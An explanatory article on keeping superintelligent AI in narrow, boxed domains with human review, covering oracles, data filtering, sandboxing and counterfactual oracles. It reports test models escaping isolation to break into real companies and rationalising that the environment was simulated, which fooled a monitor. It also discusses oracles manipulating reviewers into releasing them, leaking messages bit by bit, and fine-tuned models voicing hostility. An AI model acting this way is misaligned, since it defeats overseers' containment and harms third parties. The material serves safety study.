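# Confining superintelligent AI to narrow domains under human review

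## What the proposal is and where it comes from

Confining superintelligent AI to narrow domains under human review is a strategy for using AI systems more capable than people without trusting them. Each system works on a single subject, on computers with no outside connection, and can only give answers. People study every answer and must approve it before it can affect the world. Parts of the idea go back at least to the 1980s.

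A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans, either in one domain (a narrow superintelligence) or in nearly all of them (a general one). A pocket calculator is a narrow superintelligence in arithmetic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this example in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's summary for a reading group on the book.

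An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Boxing means running an AI system on isolated machines with few, controlled inputs and outputs. A compartment is one confined system together with the limits on its subject, knowledge, tools and contacts. The channel is the route by which an answer leaves the compartment, together with any limits the operators set on the answer's form and length. A reviewer is a person who must approve the answer before it has any effect.

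### One request from start to finish

Suppose a pharmaceutical company runs a compartment for drug design. The system inside is far better than any medicinal chemist at finding molecules with a desired effect. Its operators have given it knowledge of chemistry and enough biology to predict how a molecule behaves in the body, but not the news, the names of the company's staff or any description of the machines it runs on. It has no internet connection, no laboratory robot and no way to message another AI system.

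Suppose a company's research team wants a pill that blocks an enzyme involved in a kidney disease. The team specifies the enzyme, the dose it hopes for and the side effects it cannot accept. An operator checks that the request is legitimate, since a request for a nerve agent could have much the same form, and then enters it. The system returns a candidate molecule, written as a structural formula, and a synthesis route, which is the ordered list of reactions a chemist could use to make the molecule from materials on sale. The channel carries only the formula and the route, without any text arguing for the candidate.

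Chemists check whether each reaction in the route would work, whether anything along the way could explode or poison the person making it, and whether the steps produce the molecule shown in the formula. Toxicologists compare the formula with compounds known to damage the liver or the heart and run their own prediction software on it. Both groups send written opinions to a release board, which can approve a small first batch, ask for changes or refuse. Nobody buys the starting materials until the board approves, so a refused answer remains text in a file.

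Because approval comes before synthesis, the reviewers have to judge a molecule that nobody has made, without tissue samples or animal data. A good chemist can assess much of a synthesis route on paper, but can't tell from it whether the drug causes cancer after ten years of daily use. The company can add further approvals before animal tests and before human trials. Those would catch more problems, but by then people would already be handling the molecule.

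### The two claims underneath

The strategy rests on two claims. The first is that a confined system cannot do harm directly. Without a network connection, a robot or money, the drug-design system cannot order a chemical or start a reaction, whatever it computes. The second is that people can stop harmful answers. If the first claim holds, the system can hurt someone only through its answers, so reviewers need to check only those.

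Each claim is of little use without the other. If the box is perfect but the reviewers are careless, they can approve a poison and the company will make it. Even excellent reviewers can't stop a system from reaching the outside by a route they aren't watching. Measures that support one claim can also weaken the other. For example, leaving out the covering letter strengthens the box by removing a way for the system to persuade the reviewers, but it also leaves the chemists without an explanation of why the molecule should work, where they might have found the mistake.

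The second claim is odder, because the company built the system to find molecules that its chemists cannot find, and now asks those chemists whether the molecules are any good. The claim could still be right, since people can often recognise a solution they could never have produced. But it isn't obvious that chemists can do this with drugs, and how far the claim holds will vary a great deal with the subject.

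The two claims also don't cover misuse by people. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom points out that someone might misuse an oracle even if it works exactly as intended. The operator who screens requests and the board that approves the batch address this risk only if they are not misusing the oracle themselves.

### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

Bostrom sorts the methods for controlling a superintelligence into two families. Capability control aims to limit what the system can do so that, as John Danaher puts it in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), "whatever its motivations might be, it cannot pose a threat to human beings". Motivation selection tries to give the system goals that are good for people, or at least harmless to them.

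Each family has several members. *Motivation selection method*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four on its side:

- direct specification, where designers write the goals or rules out explicitly;
- domesticity, where they give the system modest goals that keep its activity small;
- indirect normativity, where they specify a procedure for working out the right values and leave the working-out to the system;
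- augmentation, where they start from a mind with acceptable motives and make it more intelligent.

Bostrom's other category consists of boxing, incentives to cooperate, tripwires (tests that shut a system down when they detect trouble) and stunting (deliberately limiting a system's intellect or knowledge). In these terms, the drug-design compartment is a box around a stunted system, and people control the only way in or out.

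Confinement appeals to people who doubt that AI goals can be made reliable, because a company that confines its system does not have to prove anything about the system's goals. Even if the system would prefer to poison the patients, its formula would still have to pass review by toxicologists. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) starts from the danger of a superintelligence with flawed goals, notes that the general problem has proved harder than expected, and considers the oracle as a narrower approach to it.

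In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that safety does not require a guarantee of good behaviour from a superintelligent system, because people can get the work done with arrangements of systems that no one has to trust. He also argues that such a guarantee would not be enough, because incompetent or malicious people could always build something worse. The second claim seems right, since no property of one company's system constrains what another company builds. The first depends on whether those arrangements work.

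*Correction: the garbled sentence just above should read "The second half of this is on firm ground: no property of one company's system constrains what another company builds."*

A confined system's goals still matter. Grace reprints an old reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, to people who think an oracle would need no goals because it only answers questions. He argues that a system needs something that works like a goal to direct its own search, because it must choose what to learn and which of countless possible answers to pick out. The reviewers have good reason to care what the system is aiming for, because ordinary mistakes would be scattered, while a system that aimed to get a bad molecule approved would put the fault where the toxicologists are least likely to look.

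*Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, notes Bostrom's view that it is hard to stunt a system enough to prevent it from improving itself out of control while keeping it useful.

### Early history

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is the usual starting point. The book is mainly about nanotechnology, which Drexler also wanted inspected before release. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes a scheme that divides nanomachines into experimental devices and approved products. Once a device passed inspection, manufacturers could make it cheaply and in bulk. The release board in the drug example has much the same role as this inspection.

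The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge rejected Drexler's ideas about AI in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). In his account, Drexler proposed that people could hold superhuman machines within rules or physical confinement, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge calls confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

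At that ratio, the system does a year of thinking in about 32 seconds of its masters' time, and about 900 years of thinking in a reviewer's eight-hour day. Vinge regarded a mind that was merely faster as the mild case. He expected a mind of a different quality to be even stranger to us, as a human mind is to a dog.

Vinge's thought experiment is a good one, but it is only a thought experiment, and it assumes a prisoner with many advantages. The prisoner knows what a house is, what masters are like and what they might want to hear, and can offer advice on any subject. The drug-design system has only a formula and a list of reactions to work with. Vinge's argument therefore applies most strongly to a general system in open conversation, the situation that the later AI-box experiments acted out with human players. The argument is weaker against a narrow compartment, though how much weaker depends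 on how narrow the compartment is in practice.

Vinge also objected to building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the unrestricted one. This objection applies to compartments as well, and better engineering does not resolve it.

Drexler says he already had another version in mind by then. In a note to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he recalls that around 1990 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish it. The idea was to get trustworthy answers from several different untrustworthy AI systems by having them check one another and preventing them from cooperating. Drexler regrets any confusion that the delay in publishing caused. This is his own recollection, decades later, but if it is accurate, Vinge's example of a lone prisoner does not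 apply to the version Drexler had in mind, because the other systems would have reasons to report an escape plan.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Much of the discussion's vocabulary comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, which distinguishes four types of AI system. The drug company could in principle use any of them. An oracle would give the company a formula and a route for making the drug. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, so it would run the laboratory itself, produce the pills and stop. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range, so if it were given the aim of ending kidney disease, it would pick its own projects. A tool is software that does not pursue goals.

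According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks a genie looks more dangerous than an oracle, because anyone who wants to confine a genie securely might do better to give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints instead. A synthesis route is one example of such a blueprint.

Bostrom does not think the types differ in what they could ultimately achieve, because each could more or less imitate the others. If a company asks an oracle what to do next and follows every answer, the oracle is close to being a sovereign that acts through people. The drug-design system remains an oracle in practice because people sometimes reject its answers. Bostrom also warns that the ranking by safety is less obvious than it looks, partly because depending on a single human is dangerous. A release board with several members is one way to address that danger.

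Drexler and Bostrom use the word "oracle" differently. Drexler means a question-answering system that is not an agent. Bostrom includes such systems, but also rational agents that can act only by answering questions. These agents are the hard case, and a strategy that is supposed to work regardless of the system's goals has to handle them.

### A composite, and usually a supplement

No single document sets out the whole strategy. The idea of boxing the AI comes from the oracle literature, and the idea of having AI systems check one another comes from Drexler. Limiting AI to narrow domains has more recent advocates, including Drexler, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and Microsoft. Not all of these sources endorse every part, and an argument against one part may not refute the others.

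Many people who take confinement seriously, including Nick Bostrom, recommend it only as a supplement to alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university outline of the book's argument, presents his conclusion that people must control a superintelligence through its values, partly because capability control is ineffective. According to an essay from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom thinks either kind of control has to be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it may have a decisive advantage over the people trying to control it.

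Confinement can be worth adding to efforts to give a system safe goals even if it sometimes fails, because the system may have harmless goals anyway. Someone who has given up on making the goals safe and relies on confinement alone needs the restrictions and the reviewers to stop a system that is trying to get past them.

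## Confining a system to one domain

The makers of the drug-design system have to ensure that it knows chemistry, some biology and almost nothing else. Most of today's strongest AI systems are large language models. In the first stage of their training, called pretraining, they learn by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The text covers politics, computer security and persuasion as well as chemistry, and the model learns something about all of them.

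### Ways to make a system narrow

The most direct method is to choose the training text. For example, a company can try to remove every document about computer networks. The model can still learn about networks from documents the filter misses, or work things out from the text that remains. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from fragments quoted in them.

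A company can also build a specialist by distillation, which usually means training a small model to imitate a large one on a single subject. The small model has less room for unrelated knowledge, but it copies the large model's faults along with its skill. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) mentions a proof of concept that used distillation to suppress a capability, but only in models with up to 500 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions or more.

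Unlearning trains a finished model further until it does badly on the unwanted subject. Much of the knowledge seems to remain in the model. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, one of the stronger unlearning methods quickly wore off when they trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles with no special connection to the suppressed subject. A company that applies unlearning and later updates its model for an unrelated reason could undo the safeguard without noticing.

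The company can also leave the model unchanged and restrict its tools and memory. It can withhold a web browser and a way to run code, and erase the system's working memory after each request. The system keeps all its knowledge, but it can't accumulate facts about the people who send the requests, and it can act on what it knows only through its answers.

### Drexler's specialists and services

Drexler's most detailed plan for keeping an AI system narrow, set out in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), begins with the learner. It assumes that AI systems can already build better AI systems, that people can't read what is inside them, that commercial pressure ensures people will use them anyway, and that the control problem remains unsolved.

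Drexler proposes using one AI system to rewrite another to its minimum description length (MDL), making it as small as possible while keeping its ability to learn. This should remove most of the system's knowledge, which takes up space and is easy to restore later. His main example is vocabulary. A system that has lost its dictionary can't work out what was in it, because logic alone doesn't determine whether the missing language was English, Chinese or Klingon. The process would also remove most of biology and history, as well as detailed plans for acting in the world, which depend on facts about the world. Ordinary distillation, by contrast, copies a model's knowledge of a subject.

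People then teach copies of this nearly empty learner one subject each and record everything they put in. They can shrink each specialist again to remove its ability to learn. After each task they restart it from a saved copy, so it retains nothing from one request to the next. To design a hypersonic aircraft, they would combine specialists in structures, heat and airflow with another system that translates between the specialists and the human users.

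Drexler concedes that what a system could infer from informal knowledge about the world "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". If the drug company's request mentions kidneys, daily pills and unacceptable side effects, a very intelligent system can infer a good deal about the people asking. He also warns that people could assemble safe components into a risky whole.

Confining a system to one domain is also difficult in practice, because a language model's ability to learn new tasks comes from the same pretraining that gives it its knowledge. Nobody has shown how to separate a superhuman ability to learn from that knowledge.

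Four years later, Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, put more weight on limiting each system's task. Under his proposal, called comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform a type of task, such as translating text or designing a component, and developing new services is itself one of the services. Together they could do everything people might want from a general superintelligence, without any one system pursuing broad goals of its own. Mateusz, in *Bounded AI might be viable*, describes a service as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

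The bounds are supposed to remove an AI system's reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. Bostrom argues that a very wide range of long-term goals would create these reasons, since survival and resources help with almost anything. Drexler replies that the reasons apply to goals about the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating. Gathering resources would waste effort on a task that ends in seconds, and developers can train systems not to waste effort. In the same way, the drug-design system would find a molecule, write out the synthesis route and stop.

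I think this argument shows that a superintelligent system could have bounded goals, but not that a particular system has them. Training selects for good performance on the task, and a system with aims beyond the task might perform just as well while the developers are measuring it. Pressure for efficiency should make such aims less likely, but how much less is unknown.

### Aguirre, Microsoft and Bounded AI

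*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a rule for the whole industry based on three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under this rule, a system that has all three to a high degree should not exist, at least until people know how to control it. Developers may build systems with one of the properties, or with two if they take great care. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is highly intelligent and a self-driving car is autonomous, but both are narrow. A system that answers questions on every subject is general and may be very intelligent, but it isn't autonomous because it doesn't act.

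Aguirre would enforce the rule largely through liability. Developers of a system with all three properties would have to pay for the harm it does even if they were not at fault, and every company involved in making it would share the responsibility. A developer would face only ordinary liability if it showed that its system is weak, narrow or passive. Governments would also cap computation, starting at 10<sup>27</sup> operations in total and 10<sup>20</sup> per second while a model runs.

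The drug-design system is both narrow and passive, and either property would qualify it for the lighter treatment. That seems too lenient for a system that could design a nerve agent. Aguirre acknowledges in a note that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. He says in another note that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, which is more worrying for the strategy. If he is right, a company that keeps improving its drug designer may end up with a more general system than it wanted.

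Microsoft has adopted some of the same language. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, announced a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that work on particular problems, tend to be specific to one domain and have limited autonomy. Suleyman expects such systems to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than a general superintelligence, and his leading example is medical diagnosis. He doesn't explain how Microsoft would keep a system inside its domain.

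The first application on Suleyman's list is also a strange fit for confinement to one domain. It is a personal AI companion that would help everyone learn, get things done and feel supported, so it would probably need to cover almost every subject. Suleyman also acknowledges that developers of less safe systems might be able to move faster.

The Bounded AI proposal, written by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis, is more specific about the boundary. Mateusz asks developers to state how large a system's effects could be inside and outside its domain, and how easily people could interrupt them in each case. The system should be capable enough to be very useful but lack the combination of abilities that would make it uncontrollable. He calls this range of capability the "Goldilocks Zone" and admits that it may not exist.

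One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for drugs and tests them on cells or lab-grown miniature organs. It needs to understand the scientific literature, choose which molecules to search and design experiments. It must not be good at modelling human psychology, or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere. A trustworthy outside party, either a person or a conventional program, assesses every experiment before it runs.

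Mateusz rules out domains that people still understand poorly and where a mistake could do great harm. His example is AI safety research, though he would allow a bounded system to handle parts of it that people can check. The exclusion is sensible, but AI safety research is one of the jobs for which people would most like superhuman help.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would limit an AI system's agency but not its subject matter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI". It would develop theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, stating how uncertain its answers are, but it would have no goals of its own in the world. Such a system could have full knowledge of toxicology and persuasion, because its safety would come from having no goals to use that knowledge for. The drug company instead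 hopes that a system with bad aims would lack the knowledge to carry them out.

### Does the missing knowledge stay missing?

O'Brien and colleagues ran one of the largest public tests of data filtering. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They trained some models on all the text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The simplest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more careful filter, used in the final stage, passed the flagged documents to a second program that assessed their content. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

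The standard multiple-choice test was an unreliable measure of what the filtered models knew. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built another version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no apparent loss of general ability. The effect of filtering also withstood deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods withstood.

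In the same experiment, a filtered model could still answer questions when the researchers gave it a relevant passage, because it had kept the ability to reason about the facts it lacked. So if a scientist at the drug company pastes a toxicology paper into a request, the system can use that knowledge until the request ends. The company could take advantage of this by keeping sensitive material in a separate library and releasing it only for approved work. But it is also a serious weakness for compartments, because the operators have to control every request as carefully as they controlled the training data.

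Rathi and Radford tried a finer filter, meant to make models bad at medicine but still good at biology, which is close to the separation a drug company might want. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on biology questions. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew.

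A later experiment, however, suggests that filtering is easy to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered out medical text, then measured how much of it was needed to bring the model's predictions back to the level of an unfiltered model. For a model of about one billion parameters, 0.1 million tokens were enough. They then tried adjusting the model at regular intervals throughout pretraining to make it worse at predicting medical documents. This raised the figure to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as much, but still only about one ten-thousandth of the text used in pretraining.

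These numbers look far worse than the 300 million tokens in the 2025 experiment, but the two tests measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing, which may partly reflect style and common phrases. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model could answer questions about particular facts. A model could plausibly learn to sound medical long before it knew much medicine. I would treat the 2025 result as better evidence about facts. The later result suggests that the answer depends heavily on what people measure.

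Suppression was meant to weaken the models in medicine, but it also did some harm in the neighboring field of biology. The researchers scored how badly each model predicted the correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model. In the largest models, filtering alone worsened the medical score by 1.27 and the biology score by 0.44. Adding suppression raised those figures to 4.09 and 0.59.

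All of these experiments measure how easily a person can restore the missing knowledge. In a compartment, the company controls the training, so it matters more whether the system can work out that knowledge itself. Experiments on small models that struggle with exam questions provide little evidence about this. A superintelligent chemistry system might rediscover a good part of toxicology from what it knows about molecules and cells, but it would have more trouble working out who heads the release board.

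### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often make a specialist by fine-tuning, which means training a general model further on a smaller set of examples. Jan Betley and his colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on examples from one domain can also change a model's behavior outside it. They fine-tuned OpenAI's general model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user.

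The researchers then asked the model about things unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers. In a comparison case, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad change did not appear. The code was just as insecure in both cases, so the effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions.

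The examples showed the model doing something harmful, which most training for drug design would not, so the result doesn't mean that every specialist model turns hostile. But a set of chemistry examples could contain bad advice that nobody has spotted, and testers who only ask about chemistry might miss any hostility it causes. The experiment also gives a reason to prefer systems that were narrow from the beginning, because a program that has only handled molecular structures has no views about humans that fine-tuning could change.

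### Specialists or general models?

If specialists were the best systems in every field, companies would build them anyway, and limiting systems to one domain would sacrifice little performance. As of 2026 the evidence is mixed, and it favours general models in two of the three fields considered here.

Microsoft's example of a domain-specific superintelligence in medicine is MAI-DxO. Suleyman reports that it solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where doctors reach about 20% at most. The comparison favours the system, because the doctors worked without reference books or colleagues. MAI-DxO is software that organises the work of general language models, and its best result came with OpenAI's o3, so the task is narrow but the model performing it was trained on text about almost every subject.

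In mathematics, general models overtook specialist systems in about a year. In 2024, two specialist systems from Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard, and general models have stayed ahead since.

Biology is the best case for specialized systems. Mateusz cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a bounded system that already delivers important benefits. Aguirre estimates that it took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4. But AlphaFold doesn't decide which protein is worth studying or what experiment to run next, so researchers who want help with those questions turn to general models.

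A true specialist might therefore be enough for the drug company to find molecules. It is less likely to be enough if the company also wants the system to read the literature and plan trials. Aguirre suggests a compromise in which a developer uses half its computation for general training and half for training on a narrow range of tasks. That could well produce an excellent drug designer, but the system would also have near-human general intelligence, which is much of what the domain limit was meant to prevent.

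### Broad knowledge and a narrow task

Drexler answers that a system can know about everything and still do only one safe task, and his example is again translation. A good translator needs to know about sport, chemistry, history and human motives because people write about all of them, but the task is still to turn one piece of text into another. He adds that strict boundaries between subjects may be inefficient, since a system that translates chemistry textbooks would benefit from having learned mathematics. He leaves open how many other tasks are like translation.

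Drexler's argument works well against the idea that broad knowledge is dangerous in itself. But a system that doesn't know what a release board is can't plan to deceive one, whatever its goals, while one that knows all about them is safe only if its training really has kept it focused on molecules. His reply therefore brings back some of the dependence on the system's goals that the company adopted confinement to avoid. His 2019 report partly makes up for this with a separate argument that diverse systems could check one another without colluding.

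The drug company can remove politics, computer security and the names of its staff from what its system knows, but even the strictest domain limit would have to leave in toxicity, because a system that doesn't know what damages the liver will propose drugs that do. The knowledge it needs to avoid poisons would also let it find them. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that a drug-design program meant to avoid toxic molecules could be made to seek them instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including known nerve agents.

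Mateusz calls a domain "high-risk" when its beneficial abilities are hard to separate from its harmful ones, and he counts medical research as one such domain. His list of forbidden abilities for the drug-search assistant includes psychology and computer engineering but not toxicology, which the assistant could hardly do its job without.

Even a system without bad aims can be dangerous. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a web version of a chapter of Aguirre's essay, points out that someone who wants chemical weapons today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to help. A capable and obedient drug-design system would remove that obstacle. The company will have to leave the toxicology in the system and control who can request a molecule, what the system outputs, and where that output goes.

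## Isolating the system and limiting its answers

If a company has to leave toxicology in its drug-design system, it needs to close every connection except the channel to the reviewers, and then decide how much information that channel should carry.

### Software and physical isolation

Operators can isolate a system with software alone. A virtual machine is a program that imitates a whole computer, so anything running inside it should be unable to touch the real machine. A sandbox is a lighter version that blocks a program from doing things its operators haven't allowed. Companies use both every day to run code they don't trust.

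Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, looked up the best-known products of this kind in a public database of security flaws. In every major product they checked, someone had found a critical flaw within the previous two years, and new flaws were still appearing at a rate that suggested many more. They think engineers could probably fix all the flaws that are easy enough for a human to find, but they see no reason to expect the result to stop something smarter than a human.

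Physical isolation, or an air gap, cuts the computer off from all outside networks, so a system that escapes its sandbox reaches only the rest of that machine. But Babcock and colleagues point out that an air gap does not protect what is inside it. A capable system could still tamper with the tests its operators run, the programs that monitor it, or the hardware, where a change might survive a restart. Drexler's practice of restarting each specialist from a saved copy therefore works only if both the machine and the copy are clean.

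Babcock and colleagues recommend combining several different kinds of barrier, so that no single flaw defeats them all. Some should stand between the system and its tripwires, so that it can't switch them off or learn what they are. The container also has to be convenient, because a researcher who finds it too awkward may disable something critical to get the work done. They consider even a good container a temporary measure for testing AI systems while people develop safer designs.

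### Connections left open by mistake

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had reached outside organisations during tests that were supposed to be isolated. All three had used the same testing firm, Irregular, for exercises in which a model tries to break into a simulated target.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The company began the review in July after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed, nor had the two affected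 organisations that Anthropic had reached by then.

Meta similarly said in August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had then exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's case, in May, involved three companies. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google about it in late July and Google made it public only after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*. Irregular called it the "same issue" as the earlier cases in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

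The companies' accounts of how the models behaved differ more. Google said its model stopped each time it realised it had entered a real company's systems. Anthropic at first described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but withdrew that judgement in September after finding a fourth case from January. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. When Anthropic later ran a new monitoring program on the most serious case, the program missed it because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated.

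These cases are weak evidence about what a drug-design system would try to do, since the models were told to break into computers and ran without their usual safeguards. They are better evidence about how reliably people isolate AI systems. The January case went undiscovered until August, even though security specialists were responsible for the isolation. Anthropic still believes that none of the four cases would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. It lists measures that might have helped, including checking every route to the internet before a test begins and watching the logs while it runs. Physical isolation would make the routes easier to check, because an inspector can spot a missing cable more easily than a wrong setting.

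### Why a perfect box is not enough

Even if the company gets all of this right and the system can affect the world only through its answers, those answers will still have effects because the company intends to act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) start from this problem in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* and consider the hardest version of it they can.

In one model, an oracle answers a question by choosing one output from o₁, o₂, …, oₙ and e. Each output from o₁ to oₙ ends the session with some reward. Output e eventually leads people to release the oracle, perhaps because it tricks them or because following it changes the world in some helpful way. An escaped oracle gets the largest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward and is clever enough to find e will always choose it, whatever the question.

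Nobody knows whether a message like e exists for a real release board. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume it does because a design that is safe under this assumption should also be safe under milder ones. They propose either removing the reward for choosing e or taking e off the list.

### The counterfactual oracle

A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only on the occasions when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing from manipulating its readers. Always switching an oracle off before anyone read its answer would also remove the incentive to manipulate, but it would leave the oracle with no incentive to answer correctly.

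After the oracle answers, a random process decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the hiding an erasure and label it E. Usually there is no erasure, so the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the answer. Once in a while there is one, and the answer goes to an automatic scorer that no person can see into. The scorer waits until the true value is known and rewards the oracle for being close to it. If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is

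R = I<sub>E</sub> · S(F, o)

where I<sub>E</sub> is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is the score.

The score has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that the best strategy is to report the expected value of F, written 𝔼(F). A common example is the negative squared error, S = −(F − o)². Suppose F will turn out to be either 0 or 10, with equal chances. An answer of 5 is always wrong by 5 and scores −25. An answer of 0 scores 0 half the time and −100 the other half, which averages −50. In general the average score is

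−Var(F) − (𝔼(F) − o)²

where Var(F), the variance, measures how widely F scatters around its average. If the oracle can't influence F, it can do nothing about the first term. It gets the best score by making the second term zero, so it answers o = 𝔼(F).

Adding I<sub>E</sub> changes which average matters. The reward is zero whenever people read the answer, so the expected reward is

P(E) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E]

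which is the probability of an erasure times the average score when one happens. The probability is a fixed number. It scales the reward for every answer equally, so it has no effect on which answer is best. And when an erasure happens nobody reads o, so o can't change F. The best answer is therefore o = 𝔼(F | E), the value the oracle expects F to have if nobody sees its prediction.

Output e no longer benefits the oracle. If people read it, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero. If an erasure happens, nobody reads it and the scorer treats it as a bad prediction. This depends on the oracle being unable to predict whether people will read its answer. If it could predict that they would read a particular answer, every possible answer would earn the same reward of zero, and the reward would not favor the correct one.

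Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the effect on predictions with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies' profits were the whole numbers from 25 down to 0. A published prediction influenced investors and customers, so the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained oracle predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

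The network learned only when its predictions were erased. Its error on unpublished predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it was predicting what would happen if its prediction went unpublished. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do better to predict 10.5, because publishing that figure would raise the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5 and so make the prediction exactly right. The simulation shows what the counterfactual oracle predicts, but it doesn't test whether the design would restrain a superintelligence, because the network had no way to escape and was far too simple to look for one.

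For the drug company, this design works best with questions about molecules that its chemists already have. They could ask by what percentage a given compound will reduce the enzyme's activity in a standard laboratory test. Whenever an answer was erased, the company would still have to run the test and send the result to the scorer. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medical treatments, that the answers people read are only as good as the scoring of the erased ones. A test that takes an afternoon is fine, but a question about cancer after ten years of daily use would take ten years to score.

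Asking for a new molecule is much harder. To score a hidden answer, a machine would have to make and test a compound that no person had looked at, which the release board exists to prevent. The company could have software estimate the compound's quality instead, but then the oracle would be rewarded for whatever the software rated highly.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

The other design restricts the oracle to a list of permitted answers, L, that excludes e. In the extreme case, L contains only "yes" and "no", and either word seems unlikely to persuade a chemist to do anything. For longer answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only messages shorter than that, but nobody has a good way to make this estimate.

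Each reward the oracle receives must also depend only on its current answer, so that it gains nothing by giving up reward now to help with a later message. One yes or no a day for three years comes to about 1,100 bits, enough for a message of nearly 140 characters. An oracle maximizing its total reward over those years could spell out such a message a little at a time, even if each answer was safe on its own. Splitting one long answer among several oracles can bring the danger back, unless people can check each part before asking for the next.

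The design can still rank things. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a list of companies, with the question of which one's shares will do best over the next week. If r(o) is the position in which the chosen company actually finishes, the reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies on the list. The best company earns the oracle 1 and the worst earns it 0. With ten companies, picking the one that comes third earns 7/9.

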